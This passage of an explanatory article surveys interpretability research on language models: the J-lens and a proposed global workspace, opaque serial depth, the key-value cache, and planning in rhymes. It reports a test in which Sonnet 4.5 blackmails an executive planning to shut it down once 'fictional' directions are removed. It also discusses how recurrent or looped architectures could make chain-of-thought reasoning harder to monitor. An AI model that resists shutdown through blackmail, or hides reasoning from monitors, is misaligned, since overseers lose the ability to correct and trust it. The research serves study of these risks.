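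Removing 176 J-lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model. On a second test, about hidden instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such directions raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement on this test must have come through other directions, or through changes that the lens doesn't detect.

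### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black". To read longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried a substitute, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they collected passages that stop just before the word and averaged the model's activations there. They then subtracted the average for the other words and corrected for how activations normally vary. Swapping the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate step.

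Even a complete vocabulary wouldn't show how concepts relate. For example, a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which concept belongs with which. Some lists make no sense to a reader, and nearly all lists from roughly the first third of the model are noise. This is either because the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words or because the average Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output.

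The method also looks only for representations that affect words, so it can miss anything the model uses in another format. The character-counting experiment shows that a model can act on information that doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might be just as invisible, which matters for safety monitoring. The lens did show relevant concepts in a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing directions for words like these raised blackmail attempts from none in 180 runs to 13.

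Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's closed models, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic has released code for the method, and Neuronpedia hosts a version for open-weight models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for a set of commentaries Anthropic invited. The Gemma example in *J-Space* reproduces the lens's reading of one prompt, which is weaker evidence than a successful swap.

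### Is the J-space a global workspace?

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared, limited-capacity channel that the other systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. They take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

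Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that describes the workspace as a network of neurons. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the discovery a landmark. But they pointed out that early drafts of the research didn't demonstrate ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace.

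Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it usually stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This only partly supports the theory, because the part of the activation outside the J-space also switched, though somewhat less sharply.

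Dehaene and colleagues also questioned the capacity of about 25 concepts, because human working memory usually holds three or four items. A test with lists of words suggests that the two figures don't measure the same thing. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read just a few of them. Many active vectors can therefore represent one general idea.

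A workspace with limited capacity should also make it harder for a model to do two things at once. The researchers had the model copy a sentence while thinking about two subjects, and both subjects appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When a calculation replaced one of the subjects, its answer and the remaining subject shared a token much less often than chance would predict. The answer appeared in the lens in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the model had only the calculation to do.

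The structural resemblance to the brain is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues have not shown that the rest of the model consists of isolated specialist systems. In the brain, signals that travel back and forth between regions keep information in the workspace, but within a single pass through a transformer, signals only move forward through the layers. The J-space also isn't a separate group of neurons, since its directions share the same units as everything else in the residual stream. *J-Space* suggests a more modest interpretation, in which a shared format is useful to any system that must keep intermediate results for later computations. The swap experiments directly support this interpretation, which doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

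## How earlier processing reaches later tokens

A model writes a long answer over many passes through its layers, and its processing at one position can affect later positions in two ways. The token it writes enters the next pass at the first layer, and attention heads at later positions read from the key-value cache. Editing the model's text changes both the tokens and the cache, so separating their effects requires further experiments.

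### The depth limit

Layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values at position $j$ from the stream that the previous layer left there:

$$k_j^{\ell} = W_K^{\ell}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{\ell-1}), \qquad v_j^{\ell} = W_V^{\ell}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{\ell-1})$$

Suppose that in a model with 80 layers, layer 60 works out at position 10 that a question is about Texas. The result is in $x_{10}^{60}$, which affects the keys and values of layers 61 to 80, so only those layers can read it at position 11. The output of layer 80 affects only the logits, not any keys or values, so it can reach later positions only through the token that the sampling program picks. If the model writes " Texas", the word enters at layer 1 and every layer can use it.

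Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a result people can read, such as a written token. Each operation takes at most two numbers as input. Adding 4,096 numbers therefore counts as 12 steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, until one sum remains.

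For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 11,662 sequential steps at the model's maximum text length. Only 340 of those steps come from the length of the text. A longer text lets the model do more work in parallel, but hardly any more in sequence unless it writes down intermediate results. A problem that needs enough dependent steps should therefore force the model to write some of them out.

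Some evidence suggests that models run into this limit on two-step questions. According to *Hopping Too Late* (2024), the lower layers usually resolve the first step and the upper layers the second. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second. Researchers tested this by copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and running the model from there, a method called "back-patching", and this often corrected wrong answers.

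*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead attributes the benefit of back-patching to strengthening the early layers' weak recall of facts for the later step. It also explains the benefit of writing out intermediate steps without appealing to depth, since a written name gives later tokens more context for recall. Both explanations predict that writing "Texas" helps, so the success of written reasoning doesn't show which is correct.

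### How much each route can carry

Llama 3.1 8B picks each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so one token can carry at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. For the same token, the cache stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for 8 key-value heads in each of 32 layers:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers}$$

At 16 bits per number this comes to about a million bits, or more than 60,000 times what the token can carry.

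But this figure measures storage, not the information the model uses. A text of 1,000 tokens contains at most 17,000 bits, while its cache takes up about a billion. Anyone with the weights could compute the cache from the text, so in that sense nearly all of those bits are redundant. The cache also seems to hold more than the model needs. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a full cache for every layer is redundant, and proposes sharing it between layers to save memory. No head reads the whole cache. At each position, a head in Llama 3.1 8B receives one weighted average of the stored values, which is 128 numbers long.

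The 17-bit figure can also be misleading. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 2, someone who already knew the probabilities would learn only 0.76 bits on average from seeing which token the program drew. If the program always took the top token, they would learn nothing. But the early layers at the next position haven't computed those probabilities. The token gives those layers the result of all the layers at the previous position, so even a fully predictable token can be useful.

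### What the cache holds beyond the text

The equation for keys and values contains no random numbers and no record of who wrote the text. With the weights fixed, the cache at position $j$ depends only on the tokens $w_1$ to $w_j$:

$$(k_j^{\ell},\, v_j^{\ell}) = F_\ell(w_1, \ldots, w_j)$$

A service can therefore delete the cache, run the model over the same text again, and get the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. The cache saves computation but adds no information beyond what the text and weights determine. Its contents can still be hard for a person to read, because they may include intermediate results that the model never wrote out.

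A prefill therefore leaves the same cache as identical text the model wrote itself. Suppose a user inserts " Rome" after "The capital of France is". The keys and values at every position are the same as if the sampling program had drawn " Rome" by chance. In both cases, the stream at " is" contains the model's prediction of " Paris". Nothing in the cache marks " Rome" as someone else's word. A model could still detect that the word was unlikely, and experiments on prefill detection test for this ability.

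Researchers can change a model's cache without changing the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect this, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. Without the document, the figures were 0.3 and 0.2 per cent. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference must have come through the cache. Later positions can therefore use information about earlier internal states, though in this case the text alone would never have produced that information.

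Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, and the chat service deletes the reasoning before the user's next message. The answer now directly follows the question, so the service has to recompute the answer's keys and values. Neither the remaining text nor the recomputed keys and values carry anything from the reasoning except what the answer reveals. If the model explains on the next turn how it reached its answer, it has to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer.

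If the service instead deleted only the cache entries for the reasoning and kept the old ones for the answer, traces of the reasoning could survive. The model computed the answer's entries while it could still attend to the reasoning, so the cache would hold information missing from the remaining text. A written summary avoids this because only its words carry over. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that replacing a long context with a written summary doesn't increase a system's opaque depth, while storing activations as a memory for later use does.

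### Recurrent layers and loops

Some newer layers replace the growing cache with a state of fixed size, which they update at every token. Mamba is a well-known design of this kind, and hybrid models combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention. In simplified form, the update is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $h_t$ is the state and the layer computes $a_t$ and $b_t$ from its input at position $t$. The tokens and weights still determine the state, so it holds no more of a secret than a cache does. But the layer can't look up an earlier position separately, because the state has already blended them all together.

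A recurrent state also moves information to the right without moving it up a layer. After 1,000 tokens, it may have gone through 1,000 updates within a single layer. In Mamba, these updates mostly don't get around the depth limit, because they are linear and any two combine into one. If $h_1 = 2h_0 + 1$ and $h_2 = 3h_1 + 4$, then $h_2 = 6h_0 + 7$. Combining neighbouring updates in pairs reduces 1,024 of them to one in ten rounds. A recurrent network that applies a nonlinear function at every step has no such general shortcut, so its depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

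Sheffield and colleagues work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and want developers to report the depth of their models. They estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

for $L$ layers, a stream of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens. With 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, as in Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. They count operations somewhat differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

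By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Kimi K3, which uses a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, has a noticeably higher depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this increase somewhat concerning, though moderate. Gated DeltaNet's updates can be combined, as Mamba's can, but combining them takes more computation.

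A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Running all 32 layers of the example twice would double its depth to 5,248. Systems such as Meta's Coconut feed the final hidden state back into the first layer in place of a written token. After 1,000 such steps the depth would be about 2.6 million, and none of the intermediate results would appear in the text.

Loops became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI limits its use of recurrence in Astra to keep the written reasoning legible, and argues that running 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

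This reassurance depends on how the model uses its cache. In an ordinary looped model, the first loop at one position can't read what the second loop computed at an earlier position, but it can if the loops share a cache. Results from later loops can then feed into earlier loops at later positions, so the longest computational path grows with every token. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra's cache works, or whether its statement about depth refers to one token or a whole response.

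Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. They think greater depth could be a significant cause, but the public evidence is inconclusive. Their measure can't show whether people understand a model's reasoning, because they count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it from human text, even if later training has made the reasoning garbled. A low depth limits how much a model can compute between written tokens, but those tokens still may not mean what they appear to mean.

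### Blocking the path from earlier positions

Attention knockout tests the cache route by cutting connections between positions while leaving the text unchanged. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues set the attention scores for chosen positions to minus infinity, so those positions get zero weight after the softmax. They did this for all heads in several neighbouring layers and measured the change in the probability of the model's answer.

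The remaining weights still add up to 1, so a knockout also strengthens the connections it leaves in place. In the earlier example, a head gave 78 per cent of its attention to " France" and 11 per cent to " capital". With " France" blocked, " capital" would receive 48 per cent, and this increase could cause some of the damage.

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, but in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about which fact is needed, here the owner, before it receives the answer.

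They also used the logit lens to see what the stream contains at the subject's last token. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of this information came from the early MLPs, and in about 70 per cent of cases attention heads then extracted the answer. If the same holds for "The capital of France is", the stream at " France" contains many facts about France, and heads at the last position pick out the capital.

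Other models follow this pattern only partly. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockouts in several languages and found a similar flow to the last position, mainly in layers 10 to 20. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. The claim that heads carry facts from the subject to the answer is therefore better supported than the claim about which components recall them.

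The test is less precise for recurrent layers. Mamba has no separate connection between two positions to cut, so the experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) block information from a token to every later one, which changes the positions in between as well as the last. With that caveat, the results look similar. Blocking words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 50 per cent.

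### Which written sentences matter

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Each sentence affects later ones through both its words and its cache entries. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the combined effect by resampling. They took ten hard maths problems and had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B produce one right and one wrong solution to each, with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence $S$ they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers:

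$$\text{importance}(S) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\Vert\, p(A)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the answer when $S$ stays in place, and $A'$ is the answer when the model writes a different sentence $T$ instead. Bogdan and colleagues counted only runs in which $T$ differed in meaning from $S$, because replacing $S$ with a paraphrase does little to test whether $S$ mattered.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at this sentence. An older test, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, did not show this rise because the model hadn't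 yet done the calculation.

Across all the problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt scored higher for importance than those that carried out calculations. A calculation can be necessary and still score low under resampling, because once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually redo the calculation if someone removes it. The follow-up *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is.

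Bogdan and colleagues then looked for a mechanism and found "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones about plans, doubts or checks. Different receiver heads tended to attend to the same sentences, and ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. But the attention a sentence received had an average correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. A sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it gets, so receiver heads are at best a rough guide to importance.

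Another experiment blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The later text stayed fixed, so the experiment isolated the sentence's direct effect through the cache. Its results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the two methods measure partly different things, but the agreement is modest. Blocking a whole sentence may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

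### Whether the stated steps drive the answer

A model could write a plausible series of steps but reach its answer some other way. The simplest check is to remove the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one test that does this by replacing the reasoning with "..." and another that inserts a mistake implying the opposite answer. If replacing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model can reach that answer without the written steps. It may still have used them in the original run, just as a model can use one head even though another could do the same job.

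Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, designed a task where changing one step should produce a specific new answer. Suppose the prompt states, using invented names, that the owner of Dax is Wug, the teacher of Wug is Fep and the teacher of Zib is Toma. Asked for the teacher of Dax's owner, the model writes "Wug" as its first step and then answers "Fep". The researchers ran a second prompt in which Dax's owner was Zib, and copied the activations at "Zib" into the first run where the model had written "Wug", leaving the text unchanged. If the model used this step, it should now answer "Toma".

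In Qwen3-4B, patching at layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent for patching a random position. Replacing the written word produced it in 88.2 per cent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its stated steps, particularly on the easiest problems, where the gap between text edits and patching was 20 percentage points.

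The depth limit may also explain part of the gap. A patch at layer 8 changes the keys and values only from layer 9 upward, so later positions can still read the original name from the first eight layers, whereas a text edit changes every layer. In the researchers' control, patching the underlying fact in the prompt gave the predicted answer in only 83 per cent of cases, so patching seems to replace the information incompletely even where the model must use it. The patches had no effect by layer 20 of 36, which suggests that later positions read the step's content in lower layers.

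Text edits can also give much lower figures. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K (school maths problems), 22.3 per cent on MMLU (general knowledge) and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning). The model's normal accuracy on these tests was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent respectively, so it followed errors more often on tasks where it was normally less accurate.

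Jia and Mu used different kinds of errors on the maths problems than on the other two sets, so the kind of error might have explained the pattern. In a further test, changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases on BBH's arithmetic problems, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K. Errors in wording carried through to the answer in only 6.5 per cent of cases on GSM8K. Difficulty therefore appears to matter much more than the kind of error. The exact figure for BBH is less certain, because in one group of cases originally labelled as following the error, human annotators judged that the model had ignored it 40 per cent of the time.

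The information still in the context may help explain the gap between 3.9 and 88.2 per cent. On a maths problem, the question remains in the context and contradicts the altered step, so the model can detect the error and recover the right value through attention, even if it had relied on the original step. In the lookup task, "Zib" leads directly to another stated fact, and the model would have to repeat an earlier step to find the mistake. Both tests measure the model's response to a change, which depends on how easily it can check the change as well as on how it used the original step.

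The two studies' findings on difficulty also seem to conflict. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patched steps produced the predicted answer in 68 per cent of two-step problems but only 30 per cent of six-step ones, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take as a sign that the written steps become decorative. But to pass their test, the model must complete every remaining step correctly from the new starting point, and a weak model has more chances to fail on a longer problem. Text edits also worked less than half the time on the six-step problems, which fits this explanation. Qwen3-4B did not decline in this way and stayed between 75 and 79 per cent at every length.

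## Preparing for words not yet written

Attention heads can read what earlier positions left in the key-value cache, so a model could start work on a word many tokens before writing it. But finding useful information early doesn't show that the model stored it for later. Suppose a head at position 20 reads something from position 10. Training may have rewarded the model for storing that information for later use, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching. Or the model may have computed it to predict token 11, and the later head reuses it, which the paper calls the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

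In "The capital of France is", the token " is" follows " France". Recalling Paris barely helps predict " is", so a model that recalls Paris at " France" is probably pre-caching. Recognising that the text is in English helps predict both " is" and every later word, so that information could be a breadcrumb.

A future-token probe, trained to predict a token several positions ahead from one activation, can't distinguish the two cases because it tests only whether the information is present. It can even succeed when the model has prepared nothing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

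### Training a model to ignore the future

Wu and colleagues looked for the difference in how training works. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Each position has its own loss, but its activations also affect later predictions through attention. If $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights in use at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss is

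$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_i\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big)$$

The copies are identical, but treating them separately shows where each part of the gradient comes from. The first term improves the prediction at position $i$, while the terms with $j>i$ improve later predictions by changing what position $i$ computes. If the model gives " Paris" too low a probability after " is", one of these later terms can strengthen the recall of Paris at " France".

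Myopic training removes the terms with $j>i$. The model still attends to earlier positions, but training treats the activations there as fixed inputs. The model can therefore learn to use breadcrumbs, but training does not reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in loss over ordinary training the myopia gap.

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, they designed a task that is very hard to do any other way. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a random bit $z_n$, and has to output

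$$y_n=\begin{cases}x_n & \text{if } z_n=0\\[2pt] \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n=1\end{cases}$$

A two-layer transformer can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ from the current number $x_n$ at every position in its first layer, then add up the previous ten sines in its second. Each sine is used only for later outputs, but if the first layer doesn't compute it in advance, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once from the original numbers.

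The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.096 with ordinary training but stayed between 0.97 and 1.26 with myopic training. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Probes could recover the current number's sine after the first layer of the ordinarily trained models. A linear probe can't compute this sine from the number itself, so in this case its success is good evidence that the model did. The model pre-cached even when $z_n$ was 1 only 1 per cent of the time and about 90 per cent of the sines were never needed.

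The results were different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability on geometric average. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of attending to earlier text.

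They also tested whether preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model less accurate on the current one. They trained another model only to predict the next token, using past activations from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens seems to reduce accuracy very little. Breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 gains from earlier positions, at least over 64 tokens.

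In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopia gap grew with size, and Wu and colleagues consider pre-caching non-negligible in the largest. But they started from models already trained in the ordinary way, because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of changing what a large model has already learned.

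Pre-caching and planning overlap only in part. In the artificial task, the model stores a fact about a number it has already seen, without choosing any future output. Conversely, a model might predict "accountant" early because this helps it choose "an" over "a" for the next word. That prediction is useful immediately, so even myopic training could encourage it. GPT-2's small myopia gap therefore doesn't rule out planning, and detecting planning requires evidence about particular words.

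### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues looked for planning in rhyming couplets, where the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first, many tokens earlier. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before selecting a last word that rhymed and made sense.

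The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, before the model had written any of the line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, trying one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppression might be expected to do little elsewhere, because the candidate features were active only at the line break, but the "green" feature could have worked at any position.

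Researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line ending in "light", the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but is otherwise a natural line.

A changed last word is fairly weak evidence of planning. The "rabbit" feature could sit unused in the cache until the last position, where an attention head reads it and raises the logit of "rabbit". The model would then have predicted its ending early, but the prediction would not have affected the words in between. If the prediction also works as a plan, changing it should change some of those words to suit the new ending.

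Lindsey and colleagues also found this effect when they made a second graph for "like", three words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". It had dropped the comparison, which fits "rabbit" much better than "habit", before it reached the last word. Suppressing an early prediction of the rhyme could not have caused this change unless the model was using that prediction to choose the earlier words.

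This evidence comes from a few detailed examples in a closed model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen used this reasoning to define planning, which requires a model to meet two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that fit the planned word.

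Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If a model predicts "accountant" in advance, it should write "an" first. All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when that was correct, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

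In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at "is" and activated features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero reduced the probability of "an" on prompts the model had answered correctly. Making them five times as strong greatly increased that probability on prompts the model had answered incorrectly, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on prompts where the answer was "a". The models seem to default to "a" and to need the planned word only when the answer is "an".

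Most of the effect that features like "accountant" have on the choice of article passes through other features, as we would expect if the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" happens to point partly towards "an" and raises its logit directly. They froze all the other features, so that only direct effects remained. Strengthening features like "accountant" then lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

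Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer it with a second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" because the word after it will be "1". A model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute the number but still produced errors such as "there are 1 dog", so computing the number is not enough for a model to use it when choosing the word before it.

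### Whole lines of verse

The same models showed much less planning in couplets. Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but its attribution graphs mostly showed improvisation. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads brought forward features for that line's final sound, and these features promoted a rhyming word.

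Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and also changed the words leading up to it. To find out whether the changed words suited the new rhyme, they removed the last word and had the model fill it in while still steering it towards that rhyme. The model succeeded about as often with the original line as with the changed one. The models therefore planned the rhyme in advance (forward planning) but did not strongly adapt the earlier words to it (backward planning).

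Some graphs for the largest model contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". When the researchers activated features like this in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". This happened more often in larger models, but such features appeared in only a small share of couplets. In models of this size, planning seems to extend over a short phrase at most.

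Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a very different conclusion from 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged activations over 85 lines for each of ten rhymes and used the differences to steer the models. To move from rhymes with "sing" to rhymes with "light", for example, they added

$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{-ight}}-\bar h_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

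at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In one case, Gemma 2 9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new words before "light" fit it well. In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

Maar and colleagues also tested lines the models had written without steering. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. With no rhyme left to match, the model should produce the original rhyme more often than chance only if the remaining words lead towards it. All the models did so, and the researchers conclude that implicit planning occurs in all models with at least a billion parameters.

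The shared subject of the two lines could produce some of this effect. A first line about the night may lead to a second line about stars, for which "light" is a natural ending even without planning. Steering at the first line's last word is also ambiguous, because a model without a plan would still have to attend to that word to find a rhyme, so changing the activation there would change the rhyme anyway.

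### From the rhyme word to the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two positions separately in 14 models. They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. On ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better, even though the rhyme came eight tokens later on average. In Gemma 3, the line break's advantage over the next position grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

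Patching activations between first lines that differed only in the last word ("fright" or "fear", for example) tested whether the models relied on this information. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other line's rhyme when every layer was patched at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
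| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. The probes also worked well on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but those models continued to use the first line's last word throughout. In those two models, the probes found information that has almost no effect on the output. The Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one, so size alone doesn't determine where a model keeps its rhyme.

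Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B and found that the position where patching changed the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of this move. Patching only the path from the last word through these heads to the line break changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, compared with 63 per cent for patching the whole residual stream at the best single layer. No head had a measurable effect alone. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of lines, so the exact values are uncertain, but steering vectors computed from a larger set of prompts gave the same pattern.

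Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme at the end of the line, so they did not test for backward planning. The five heads might carry a word the model has already chosen, or only the sound it has to match. In the second case, Gemma would still improvise the word, but would attend to the line break instead of the last word before it.

### Improvisation in small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He gave them three lines of a poem and injected a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break before the fourth. In Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines then began with the injected word. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ended with the poem's rhyme.

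With the injection, 38 of the 720 lines ended in "around" or a word that rhymed with it, compared with 21 without the injection. But some of these lines only repeated the injected word. After Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word had already appeared, the count was 4 with the injection and 20 without. Here the feature had simply promoted the next word. A changed earlier word is therefore evidence of planning only if it helps to reach a new ending.

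The choice of features may explain the failure. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that act on the next token. He therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B that did not use features. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the whole activation at the line break, at every layer, from one poem to the other. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could be due to chance.

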